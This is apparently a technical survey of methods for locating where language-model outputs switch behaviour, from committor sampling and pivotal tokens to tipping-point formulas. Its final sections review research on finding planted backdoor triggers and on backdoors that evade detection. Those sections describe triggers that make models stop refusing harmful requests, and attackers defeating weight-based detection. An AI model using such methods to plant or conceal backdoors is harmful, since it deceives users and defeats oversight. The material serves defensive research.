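Along a text, the tester again measures the committor q, here the probability that the text ends in behaviour B. To estimate q at a given token, the tester generates N new endings from that token and takes the share that reach B. The standard error is √(q(1 − q)/N), or 0.05 for 100 endings when q is 0.5, and halving it takes four times as many endings.

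Repeating this at every token takes a lot of computation. For a 1,000-token text, sampling 100 endings at each token means generating 100,000 endings of about 500 tokens on average, or 50 million tokens in total. It also produces false alarms. If the true value stayed at 0.5 throughout, the difference between two neighbouring estimates would have a standard error of 0.07, and about five of the 1,000 steps would show a change of 0.2 or more by chance. A tester should check each apparent switch with fresh endings.

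A text that the model samples in the ordinary way can't contain many real switches on average. The committor q before a token equals the probability-weighted average of its values after each possible next token, so its expected change is zero. The expected sum of the squared changes therefore equals the variance of q's final value. Since q ends at 0 or 1, this variance is 0.25 if q starts at 0.5. A change of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the sum, so a text contains at most about six such changes on average.

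This limit does not apply to a text chosen because it ended in a rare behaviour. Its committor q rises from, say, 0.00001 to 1, and only the last part of that rise can be measured with 100 endings. Suppose one token raises q from 0.00001 to 0.01 and a later one raises it from 0.01 to 0.6. The estimates will be about 0, 0.01 and 0.6, so the tester will blame the later token, although the earlier one raised q 1,000-fold and the later one only 60-fold. Measuring the small values requires a rare-event method, such as path sampling, started from each prefix.

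Bisection needs far fewer endings, but it can miss switches if the curve goes up and down, as it can on a straight line between two inputs. If q climbs from 0.3 to 0.8 and returns to 0.3 before the first queried point, the search never queries that stretch.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) presents a long chain of reasoning by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, with 16 new endings generated from each of 128 line breaks. The share of correct endings swings between 0.62 and 1.00 over the first 26% of the chain, where the model sets up a calculation, gets it wrong and repairs it several times. For the rest of the chain, the share stays at 1.00. The standard error at 0.62 is 0.12, so some of the smaller swings may be noise.

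The paper also tested whether uncertainty about the next token reveals where the outcome is still open. Six of the ten most uncertain points were in the settled part of the chain, where the model was choosing between interchangeable wordings. Uncertainty may be a better sign of a change of topic. *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, 2026) asked five models to list animals. When a model moved from one group to another, such as from sea animals to pets, it gave the next animal a lower probability than when it stayed within a group. However, these moves do not affect the outcome of the text.

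### Forking tokens

The committor shows how the outlook changed along the text that the model wrote, but not what would have happened if it had chosen a different token. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured both for GPT-3.5. They first had it write a "base" answer by taking the most probable token at each step, and then did the following at every position:

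1. List the probable tokens, up to ten, that have a probability of at least 5%.
2. For each of them, let the model finish the answer 30 times.
3. Have a second model, Gemini Flash, extract the final answer from each text.
4. Work out how often each final answer occurs, both for each token separately and for all of them together, weighted by their probabilities.

This took about a million tokens per base answer, so they tested only 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

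In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model began to write "Mia Sara" and the distribution of answers became concentrated on that name. Other switches occurred at tokens that look harmless. In an arithmetic problem whose answer is 21, the most likely answer changed between $3,528 and $504 depending on whether the model followed "weekly consumption" with an opening bracket or the word "by".

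To find such switches automatically, Bigelow and colleagues calculated the distance between the distribution of answers at each position and the one at the start. A Bayesian change-point model then fits straight-line segments to these distances, compares the evidence for no break with the evidence for at least one, and estimates where the breaks are. Because the model uses only distance from the start, it misses some switches. If three answers start out equally likely, certainty in the first is exactly as far from the start as certainty in the second, so a direct jump from one to the other would leave the distance unchanged.

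The second method, survival analysis, is based on the alternatives that the model did not choose. The hazard h at a position is the total probability of the tokens that would have moved the distribution of answers by more than a threshold. With two possible answers, the paper's threshold corresponds to a shift of 0.42 in the probability of each. The survival rate, which is the chance of getting through the whole text without choosing such a token, is the product of (1 − h) over all positions. With a hazard of only 6% at each of 20 positions, the survival rate is 29%. (The paper prints the formula as 1 minus the product of the hazards, which would rise along the text, but its plots show a falling curve.)

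| Task | Answers with at least one change point | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin flip | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Multi-step factual questions (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Story writing | 7% | 0.27 |

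The two measures give very different results on the coin-flip task. No base answer contained a switch, but the model had an 80% chance of taking at least one token that would have changed the outlook while writing an answer. The base answers avoid most forks because they always take the most probable token.

The exact rates are less certain than the existence of forks. The printed formula weights each sampled ending by its probability, although sampling already favours probable endings. If the program does the same, a few of the 30 endings can dominate the average, which would make the outlook seem more settled and the jumps sharper. The tests also cover only one model, which is now old.

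### Pivotal tokens

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a faster search, which Phi-4's developers used to produce training data. The search estimates the probability of a correct answer before and after a stretch of text. If the estimates differ by less than a threshold, it drops the stretch. Otherwise, it splits the stretch in two and repeats the test on each part, until it reaches single tokens. The developers call the remaining tokens pivotal. A text of 1,000 tokens with one jump needs estimates at only about 12 positions.

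Apart from sampling error, every token this search finds is pivotal, but it finds all of them only if the success probability is nearly monotone. If the probability rises and then falls by the same amount within a stretch of text, the net change is zero and the search drops the stretch. The report's own example comes close to this. GPT-4o had a 0.31 chance of solving a mathematics problem. Choosing the word "negative" instead of "product" made success likely, and a later choice of "(a)" instead of "(b)" put it at risk again. Estimating the probability at regular intervals first, and then splitting every interval, makes the search less likely to miss such tokens, although a rise and fall within one interval can still cancel.

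The example used 529 endings per token, enough to make false jumps of 0.2 very unlikely. Many of its tokens were less probable than "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, so improbable tokens are not necessarily pivotal. Pivotal tokens are not always mistakes either. In another example, the model could either cross-multiply an equation or multiply both sides by each denominator separately. Both methods are valid, but the model was more likely to finish correctly after cross-multiplying.

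For each pivotal token, Phi-4's developers paired a token that raises the chance of success with one that lowers it, and trained the model to prefer the first. The final model scored 80.4 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 56.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A version that skipped this stage scored 77.6 and 52.4. These gains suggest that the tokens matter, but they do not measure how many the search missed.

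### Decisive sentences in reasoning models

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, so researchers usually work with whole sentences instead of tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) took ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model solves 25–75% of the time. For each problem, they collected one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning, averaging 144 sentences each, and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. Accuracy along a chain had sharp spikes and dips.

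"Thought Anchors" compares two ways of measuring a sentence's effect. The simpler one interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once. By this measure, calculations mattered most. The other lets the model continue reasoning, and by that measure the most important sentences were those that made a plan or expressed doubt, such as when the model goes back to check an earlier step. The two measures can differ on a problem like one in the paper, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts out heading for 20, four for each digit. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. If the model would almost always notice this later, forcing an answer at the start gives 20, although the committor for 19 (the probability that the model ends at 19 if it continues) is already close to 1.

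Bogdan and colleagues measure a sentence's importance by comparing the final answers the model gives when it keeps the sentence with those it gives when it writes a new one in its place. They discard cases where the new sentence means much the same as the original, since these reveal little about whether the original mattered. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a removed idea often reappears later in the reasoning, so its stricter measure uses only continuations in which the idea never returns.

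Two studies seem to disagree about how abruptly and how early a model settles on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measured the model's confidence in its final answer after each reasoning step. Across 3,119 chains, the largest single-step rise was a median of 4.6 times the second largest, and it generally came well before the end of the chain. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that in arithmetic, at most 18.8% of chains had settled on the correct answer halfway through, and at most 44.4% had done so 80% of the way through.

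Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in tasks and definitions. No single insight gives the answer to a long sum, because each digit may depend on the carry from the one before. The arithmetic study also counts a model as settled only if every later test gives the correct answer. It includes chains that end in a wrong answer, which can never meet that condition.

Some researchers avoid sampling. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) computes the exact probability that a text continues directly with a given answer, by multiplying the token probabilities for each wording of the answer and adding the results. This method has no sampling error, but it measures the answer the model gives when forced to answer immediately, without any further reasoning it would have done.

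The committor also depends on how the rest of the text is generated. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) studies masked diffusion models, which fill in the words of a text over many passes instead of from left to right. It defines one committor for generation without guidance and another for generation with guidance, which makes the output follow the prompt more closely. When the two are nearly equal, continuing the guidance would make little difference, so the program can switch it off. Similarly, for a left-to-right model, endings generated at temperature 1 can give a different switching point from endings generated at 0.6.

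### A formula for the tipping point

All these methods generate text to find the switch. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, try to predict it with a formula that borrows ideas from the physics of groups that merge and split, such as herds. They choose six phrases for a desirable outcome, such as "The Earth is round", and six for an undesirable one, such as "The Earth is flat". Running the phrases through the model and averaging the activations at the next-to-last layer gives two vectors, B and D. The same average over the conversation so far gives a third vector, C. Their order parameter, the physicists' term for a quantity that distinguishes one phase from another, is

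x = C·(D − B)

It is positive when the conversation has a larger dot product with the undesirable outcome.

A simplified model leads to the full formula. Suppose that the model has already written n sentences of type B, and that a single attention head without any learned matrices decides what comes next. The latest sentence gives the conversation a weight of exp(B·C) and each B sentence a weight of exp(B·B). The head's output is then proportional to

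exp(B·C) C + n exp(B·B) B

The next sentence is of type D if this vector has a larger dot product with D than with B. Setting the two dot products equal and solving for n gives the tipping point:

n* = [C·(D − B) / B·(B − D)] × exp(B·(C − B))

There are three cases:

- If x is positive, the model produces D immediately, so n* = 0.
- If x is negative and B·D is greater than B·B, the model starts with B. Each B sentence then pushes the head's output towards D, and the switch comes after n* sentences, rounded up.
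- If x is negative and B·D is less than B·B, each B sentence makes another one more likely, and the model never switches.

Johnson and Huo illustrate an earlier version of the formula in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) with two-dimensional vectors, B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). If the conversation is C = (0.4, −0.3), then x = −0.11, B·(D − B) = 0.08 and the exponential factor is 0.73. This makes n* just under 1, so the model writes one B sentence before it switches. In a longer conversation, each statement adds its own term. If the conversation contains this C twice, the switch comes after two B sentences. Adding two statements at (0.2, 0.2), which lean towards D, to that conversation brings the switch forward to after one B sentence, and adding two at (−0.2, −0.2) instead delays it until after four.

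The second case requires D to be longer than B, since otherwise B·D cannot exceed B·B. Real transformers rescale vectors before attention, and if the rescaling gave B and D the same length, the formula would never predict a delayed switch. Johnson and Huo argue that such details shift n* without removing the mechanism. The learned matrices in a real attention head, which the formula omits, could also restore the inequality.

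### How well has the formula been tested?

The main test used seven open models with 124 million to 12 billion weights and three contested prompts: "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?". The formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 19 of the 21 combinations. Johnson and Huo compare this with a 50% chance of being right on each combination, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001.

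Fifty per cent is too low a baseline for judging the formula, because most of the switches were immediate. In the earlier version, which used six models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, and always guessing "immediate" was right in 13, or 72%. A method that is right 72% of the time would get at least 16 of 18 about 9% of the time, and at least 19 of 21 about 4% of the time. The cases are also not independent, since all the models answered the same three prompts and some belong to the same family.

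The scoring makes the test even easier to pass. In the earlier version, the predicted switch is "immediate" if the text's average activation has at least as large a dot product with D as with B after the model has written one token. The observed switch is the first token at which the same inequality holds, so every prediction of "immediate" is correct by definition. The newer paper describes the measurement in similar terms. Whether a case counts as immediate or delayed also depends only on the sign of x, so the test provides almost no evidence about the exponential factor or the value of n*.

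A separate check, based on the meaning of the generated sentences, agreed with the token-level measure in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat". The check is better evidence because it doesn't rely on activations. But category D included off-topic and degenerate sentences, which models as small as GPT-2 often produce whatever the prompt.

The choice of phrases matters too. When Johnson and Huo resampled their six phrases per outcome, the 95% interval for the sign of x included zero for many combinations of model and prompt. They rely instead on the sign being the same across all six models for the flat-Earth and vaccine prompts. A stricter test would use phrases and prompts chosen by someone else, include more delayed switches, and compare the predicted n* with the number of sentences before the switch.

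By the last layer of Pythia-12B, x had grown to 327 to 405 times its early value for the contested prompts, compared with 25 times for the control, "What is the capital of France?". Part of this growth may come from longer activations, since making both vectors 20 times longer multiplies their dot product by 400. Length alone doesn't explain why x grew more for the contested prompts than for the control, but there was only one control. The abstract of a third paper, *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (2026), reports growth of up to 617 times and correct predictions in 94% of unambiguous cases across six models.

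The evidence from deployed chatbots is indirect because Johnson and Huo could not see the chatbots' activations. They cite a study in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o responses to high-risk prompts. They match features of that study, such as differences between subjects and responses that become steadily more harmful, to terms in the formula, but many other explanations would predict the same features.

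Johnson and Huo also analysed 207,443 chatbot messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The share of earlier messages with undesirable content was the best predictor of undesirable content in the next one, with an odds ratio of 4.7. The ratio for the user's previous message was 2.7, and the length of the conversation had no clear effect. They had posted the formula and its predictions 11 months before the data became public, and they argue that rival accounts predict a different ranking of these predictors.

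However, a simpler account gives the same order. If each conversation has its own fixed rate of undesirable messages, the share of undesirable messages so far is a better guide to that rate than any single message, and length doesn't matter. Fixed rates can't explain another of their findings, that undesirable messages cluster more than they do when the messages within a conversation are shuffled. But a gradual change of subject would produce such clusters without any tipping point.

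*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) extends the theory to several layers and reports that the calculated boundary agrees well with the points where the predicted token switches. Its formula still assumes one attention head per layer and replaces the learned matrices with the identity.

### Switches along a setting

For a setting, the tester fixes the prompt, runs the model at a series of values, and looks for the value where the output changes fastest. Fisher information measures this rate of change. If p_i is the probability of outcome i and x is the setting, it is

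F(x) = Σ (dp_i/dx)² / p_i

With two outcomes of probability p and 1 − p, this becomes (dp/dx)² / [p(1 − p)]. On the S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + exp(−kx)), the slope dp/dx is kp(1 − p), so

F = k²p(1 − p)

This is the same expression as the curvature of −log p near a steering border, so it also peaks at the switching point, where it equals k²/4. It falls to half that value about 1.8/k on either side, so for k = 40 the peak is about 0.09 wide at half its height.

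This calculation assumes that the tester has already sorted the outputs into two kinds. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, avoid the sorting by comparing whole distributions of text. For each point between two values of the setting, they average the output distribution over a few values on the left and a few on the right, and measure how different the two averages are. Their main measure is

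D = ½ Σ (P_left − P_right)² / (P_left + P_right)

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. If the model answers "True" 10% of the time on the left and 90% on the right, D is 0.64. For small steps, D is proportional to the Fisher information times the square of the step, so it peaks in the same places.

The program cannot sum over all possible texts, but a sample is enough. It generates texts at each value and uses the model's token probabilities to calculate how probable each text is at the neighbouring values. If those probabilities are not available, the tester can train a classifier to tell texts from the two sides apart.

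In the simplest test, the prompt was "T is larger than 42. True or False?", with T ranging over whole numbers. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the difference peaked sharply at 42. There was no peak for the models without instruction training, so their answers did not depend on whether T was above 42.

The method finds every kind of change, including trivial ones. When the prompt was only a number, the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenisers encode numbers up to 2020 as one token and larger ones as two. A tester has to read the outputs on both sides of a peak to see what changed.

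Arnold and Lörch, in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, measure how much of a change in a model's output a given label explains. They measure the difference between the full texts, then the difference between the labels that a judge model assigns to them. The label difference divided by the text difference lies between 0 and 1, since sorting texts into categories can only discard information. They tested this on a model while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, with the training step as the setting. The share of misaligned answers rose to 26%, but the alignment label explained only 3% of the total change in the text. The model's style had also changed, including the length of its answers.

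### Peaks in temperature

Arnold and colleagues also varied the temperature of Pythia-70M and found peaks near 0.02 and 0.5. They describe the output as frozen below the first, sensible between the two, and random above the second. But they call the second peak a crossover, a gradual change that is fastest at the peak, because it also appeared in a simple model that picks words by their overall frequency, with no interaction between words.

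A single choice between two tokens shows how this happens. If the margin is g, the favourite has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)), and the Fisher information for T is

F(T) = g²p(1 − p)/T⁴

This peaks at a temperature of about 0.24g, or 0.48 when g = 2, where the less likely token has a probability of 1.6%. The other token remains more likely at every temperature, so the peak marks only where the less likely token begins to appear. A peak along a setting therefore does not always mark a switching point where two behaviours are equally likely.

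Temperature curves can also go back and forth, as committor curves do. For a prompt about the flat Earth, Johnson and Huo found that the output of Llama-3.1-70B was irregular at low temperatures, frozen at around 0.3 to 0.4, and noisy above that. Bisection between a low and a high temperature could miss the frozen range.

### A critical task size

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, varied the size of a task. They built three simulated environments in which a language model acts step by step while keeping its own record of the world's state. In the main one, the model moves objects between rooms and containers. State size is the number of rooms, containers and items the model has to track, and dependency is the number of conditions that link each subgoal to the current state.

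Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run with a state size of 5 and in none with a state size of 20 or more. In a finer scan at the lowest dependency, it collapsed at a state size of about 14. By the same criterion, GPT-4o mini collapsed at about 19, GPT-4o at 16 and Llama-3 70B at 10. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models collapse at larger state sizes, but GPT-4o collapsed at a smaller one than GPT-4o mini.

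The simulator tracks the true state at every step, which also makes it possible to see what failed first. Near the collapse, the model's record of the world became unreliable before its first invalid action in 71–78% of failed runs, typically two steps earlier, so a drop in the record's accuracy is a useful warning sign. The record was still 79–88% accurate three steps before the first invalid action, but only 37–46% accurate by the time of that action.

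Song and Cai argue that a gradual build-up of errors would make success decline smoothly, so the sharp drop points to a limit on how much the model can track. But a gradually rising error rate can also produce a sharp drop, because one mistake can ruin a long task. If a task takes 40 steps and any mistake causes failure, an error rate of 0.1% per step gives 96% success, 1% gives 67%, 5% gives 13% and 10% gives 1.5%. The error rate could therefore rise smoothly with state size while success dropped sharply. The choice of environment also favoured a sharp drop, because Song and Cai required a fall of at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring levels of dependency in a pilot test. Only one candidate met all their criteria.

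### Is it a phase transition?

In physics, a phase transition is a change that becomes sharper as the system grows. In the limit of infinite size, some average property, such as density, jumps or has a kink. A small cluster of water molecules boils over a range of temperatures, while a kettle of water boils at almost exactly one temperature. To show that a language model has a phase transition, researchers would have to repeat a measurement at several sizes, such as different text lengths or numbers of layers, and check that the width of the transition shrinks towards zero as the size increases.

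Sharpening isn't enough if the outcome combines many steps. Suppose each token independently favours A or B, and the majority determines the text's behaviour. The switch then sharpens as the text gets longer, even though the share of tokens favouring A changes smoothly with the setting. That share is therefore a better quantity to test than the final behaviour. For the tracking task, the equivalent would be the accuracy of the model's record at each step.

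Many transitions also show hysteresis, which means the switch happens at one value when the setting rises and at another when it falls. For example, very pure water can stay liquid well below 0°C, but ice melts at 0°C. Hysteresis occurs only when a system's behaviour depends on its earlier states. A model that starts each run from the same prompt keeps nothing from earlier runs, so a scan of temperatures or task sizes with fresh runs cannot show it. A tester would have to raise and then lower the setting within one long conversation, where earlier text can affect later output. Not every phase transition has hysteresis, so its absence would not rule one out.

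None of the scans described here provides either kind of evidence. Song and Cai use "phase transition" only for a sharp change on their grid of tested values, and explicitly make no claim about infinite size or scaling laws. They also cite a 2024 study by Nakaishi, Nishikawa and colleagues that reports a critical transition as temperature changes. Arnold and colleagues define the term as a sudden shift in behaviour, and limited computing power restricted them to small models. The experiments on activation plateaus come closer to a size test, because the jumps between plateaus were steeper in larger models. But they covered only models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and did not measure whether the width of the jumps would shrink to zero.

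## Can a search find a hidden trigger, and when must it fail?

Most of the searches so far start from an example of each behaviour, or from a score that rises as the unwanted behaviour gets closer. With a hidden trigger, the searcher may have neither. A trigger is a feature of the input, such as a word, phrase or topic, that switches a network out of its normal behaviour. It can arise by accident, or someone can plant it, for example by tampering with the training data. Security researchers call a planted switch a backdoor. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally, so ordinary tests find nothing wrong.

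### Optimising towards an unknown trigger

A tester who can name the unwanted output can search for inputs that produce it. An optimiser adjusts the input to improve two scores together, one for how strongly the network favours that output and one for how plausible the input is. Without the plausibility score, the search could return any of the invisible or meaningless changes that fool ordinary networks.

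Blancas Reyes and Speyer, in *Neural Trojans*, tested this on small networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Their search learns a pattern and a mask, a grid of numbers that sets how strongly the pattern shows at each pixel:

altered image = mask × pattern + (1 − mask) × image

The optimiser applies the same mask and pattern to about 100 sample images, raising the average probability of the target digit while shrinking the mask. The final score, from 0 to 100, is high only if a small mask reliably produces the target. If the target digit is unknown, the search has to run once for each of the ten digits.

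The table shows the results for six kinds of trigger. The last column reports a second search, which looks for a small repeating texture instead of a pattern in a fixed place.

| Trigger | How often it works | Mask search | Texture search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | – | 0 | 3 |
| Small square in a fixed place | 95% | 98 | 8–11 |
| Scattered pixels | 99% | 100 | 9 |
| Small square in varying places | 90% | 100 | 9–35 |
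| Fewer shades of grey | 99% | 99 | 47 |
| Image shifted to fit a hidden grid | 90% | 64–88 | 37 |
| Strokes hollowed out | 98% | 0 | 99 |

The mask search missed all the hollowed strokes, probably because no small fixed pattern can imitate a change that depends on the shape of each digit. It also had trouble with 5 by 5 pixel squares, which its second score counted as too large. A search of this kind can find a trigger only if the trigger fits the search's definition of a plausible input.

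The search also often found triggers that nobody had planted. For the networks that responded to fewer shades of grey, it added a faint checkerboard to the blank parts of the image, which worked just as well. Blancas Reyes and Speyer conclude that a network generalises a planted trigger as it generalises everything else, so a defender can succeed by finding one of the unintended versions. They consider defence viable only because of this.

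In March 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Finding x risks and s risks by gradient descent*, proposed extending the method to language models (the title refers to risks of extinction and of vast suffering). The search would look for a request and a plan that maximise the product of three probabilities:

P("yes" to "might a human ask this?") × P(plan | request) × P("yes" to "could this plan cause vast death or suffering?")

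A language model supplies all three. The tester would then confirm any finding by repeating the request and reading the plans. The proposal assumes that the optimiser can treat text as continuous, and its author leaves testing it on a real language model to others.

But the product is a poor estimate of the risk. The first factor measures whether a request is believable, not how often people make it. The second favours short plans, because a particular 200-token plan has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰ if each token has a probability of one half. The total probability of all dangerous plans is a better measure. This is the committor before the first token, and estimating it requires sampling. A search that optimises a judge's answer may also find text that fools the judge but contains no dangerous plan.

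### How often do defenders recover the trigger?

The largest test of these searches on language models is *ToxScreen* (2026), for which Hughes, Xing and colleagues built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The trigger may, for example, make a model stop refusing harmful requests or label a harmful message as safe. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

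Three searches that used gradients to optimise a prompt never recovered a planted trigger. They found strings that make the model misbehave for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. This is expected when a search looks for the easiest switching point to reach, because a model may have many switching points and the planted one need not be the easiest.

Trying candidates worked better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts, 3.6 million runs in total, and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

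They had added the trigger to the candidates and tried each candidate in the position used in training. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, a random pool of 24,000 would include a given token only 16% of the time. Testing every single token is feasible, but there are 23 billion two-token phrases. Some of the trigger's first-place rankings also mean little. In one model, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so ranking first gave the defender no information. Hughes and colleagues point out that such behaviour is itself a warning sign, whatever the exact trigger.

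One way to separate planted triggers from other strings that also switch the behaviour is to measure how strongly the input and the weights interact. Let B be the strength of a behaviour such as refusal, read from an activation. The measure is the largest factor by which the matrix of mixed second derivatives ∂²B/∂θ∂x can stretch a vector, where θ stands for the weights and x for the input.

A one-number example shows why this could work. Suppose B = θx(1 − s), where s is 0 normally and close to 1 when a trigger makes the network bypass its refusal mechanism. The mixed derivative with respect to θ and x is 1 − s, so a trigger that sets s to 0.8 lowers it from 1 to 0.2. In the experiments, most strings that worked without being the trigger kept more than 80% of the normal value, while nearly all planted triggers fell below 80%. But the paper's description of the method gives the cutoff as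 70%, and each plotted trigger is an average over several kinds of backdoor. The separation should therefore be tested with a cutoff fixed in advance.

### Using traces of the training data

A defender can avoid searching the space of inputs if the model has memorised its training examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, trigger included, when prompted with only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. Their scanner collects outputs under 510 sampling settings, finds the strings that recur, and tests phrases from them in front of ordinary prompts. It looks for three signs of a trigger: attention from the rest of the prompt to the phrase is weak, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model usually produces. The defender does not need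 to know the trigger or the unwanted behaviour.

According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produces a fixed sentence, and none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code when triggered.

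The method depends on the model repeating the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this on a model whose backdoor is triggered by prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model generated, one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used plain sampling at a single setting rather than the full scanner, but when the trigger is a theme, the scanner has no fixed string to find. The paper's anomaly score ranked the related text second of the 512.

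The weights may also contain traces of the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary without running the model. Its top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker prepared for this test, the figure fell to 0 of 16, and the backdoor worked as well as before. In all eight models that the attacker had trained against the test, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but a defender would not know which place to trust.

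### Searching activations without a target

All the prompt searches in *ToxScreen* need a named behaviour. Mack and Turner proposed a search in 2024 that does without one. It adds a vector v of fixed length R to the activations at an early layer and looks for the v that changes a later layer most, averaged over a set of ordinary prompts:

maximise the average of ‖h_late(h + v) − h_late(h)‖ subject to ‖v‖ = R

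Here h is the early activation and h_late(h) is the later activation it produces. To find several behaviours, the search requires each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones. The tester then steers the model with each vector and reads the output. The idea is that a modest push on a trigger detector inside the network has a large effect.

According to Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Mack and Turner's search brought out several behaviours, including backdoored ones. Qin and colleagues had less success with it themselves. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt touched on a certain theme. The simplest was trained to refuse anything related to fruit, and it refused 91% of triggering prompts and 1% of others. The search without a target sometimes produced the refusal, but not consistently across prompts, and the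 vectors gave no clue to the trigger. Qin and colleagues note that a large change in activations does not necessarily indicate a backdoor. For example, a vector that switches the output to another language may change the activations far more than one that turns an approval into a rejection.

They then gave the search the model's unwanted reply as a target and interpreted the vectors by comparing them with the directions of a sparse autoencoder, many of which have a readable meaning. This recovered all three planted themes. In one case, a researcher who knew only the fixed reply worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic-sounding language.

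The same methods failed on two more realistic tasks. One model had learned from synthetic documents that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that made it warn about bananas, but none that revealed the connection to peanuts. The other task was to find what would make an unmodified model answer "Phobos and Deimos" when asked for two moons. The target-based vectors produced the answer without revealing the connection to Mars, and a simpler gradient method listed a Mars-related direction at only one of three layers, among unrelated ones. A search can therefore find an activation that switches the behaviour without revealing which inputs would switch it.

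### When the gradient gives no direction

All these searches need a score that improves as a candidate gets closer to the trigger. Suppose a trigger has three tokens, and getting only one or two of them right changes nothing. With a vocabulary of 151,936 there are about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ candidates, and no search can do better than trying them one by one. If each correct token raises the score a little, the search can find the tokens one at a time, in at most 456,000 trials.

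The same problem exists among activations. Suppose one neuron detects the trigger and outputs max(0, v·u − c), where v is the activation vector, u is a direction of length 1 and c is a threshold. Below the threshold, the neuron's output is flat and its gradient is zero, so a search gets no signal from it. A random vector of length R in 4,096 dimensions has a typical component of only R/64 along u. If R is 10 times the threshold, a random start activates the neuron about once in 10 billion tries. The chance rises to 0.07% at 20 times the threshold and 1.6% at 30 times. Longer vectors therefore activate the neuron more often, but they are also further from the activations that real text produces.

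Ordinary training often leaves a slope that a search can follow towards the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random parts of a five-token trigger and found that a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in a model with 270 million weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, three or more of the five tokens were usually enough, while Phi-4-mini was harder to activate. Triggers based on a theme can also work more broadly than intended. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, and it also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. In one of Qin and colleagues' models, the trigger needed both fruit and snow sports. On prompts with neither, the gradient pointed to snow, and on prompts about snow, it pointed to fruit.

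### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

A trigger built with cryptography need not leave any slope. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a client who pays a dishonest contractor to train a classifier. They prove that the contractor can deliver a classifier that gives any output the contractor chooses after a slight change to almost any input, and that only the contractor can compute the change.

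"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first considers a client who can query a classifier but not look inside it. It proves that no efficient algorithm can use those queries to find even one input on which the honest and altered versions differ. The proof relies on digital signatures, which are easy to check but infeasible to forge without a secret key. An almost correct signature is rejected just as a random one is. Nearly every input lies next to a switching point, but no efficient search by queries can find it. A client who can read the weights may notice the added signature check, but would still have to forge a signature to find an input that sets off the backdoor.

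The second result covers a client who has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain networks with one hidden layer, whose weights stay random while training adjusts only the output layer. If the contractor controls the random numbers used in training, no efficient test can tell a backdoored network from an honest one appreciably better than by guessing, assuming that a well-studied problem about noisy equations is hard to solve.

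The same paper shows that averaging the classifier's output over random changes to the input can remove the effect of an undetectable backdoor if the trigger is a small change.

### When detection is possible

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study which kinds of function a defender can protect. In their game, an attacker alters a function so that its output changes on one randomly drawn trigger and on at most a small share ε of all other inputs. The defender then receives a function and an input and must judge whether the input is a trigger. This is easier than searching for a trigger, because the defender already has the input to check.

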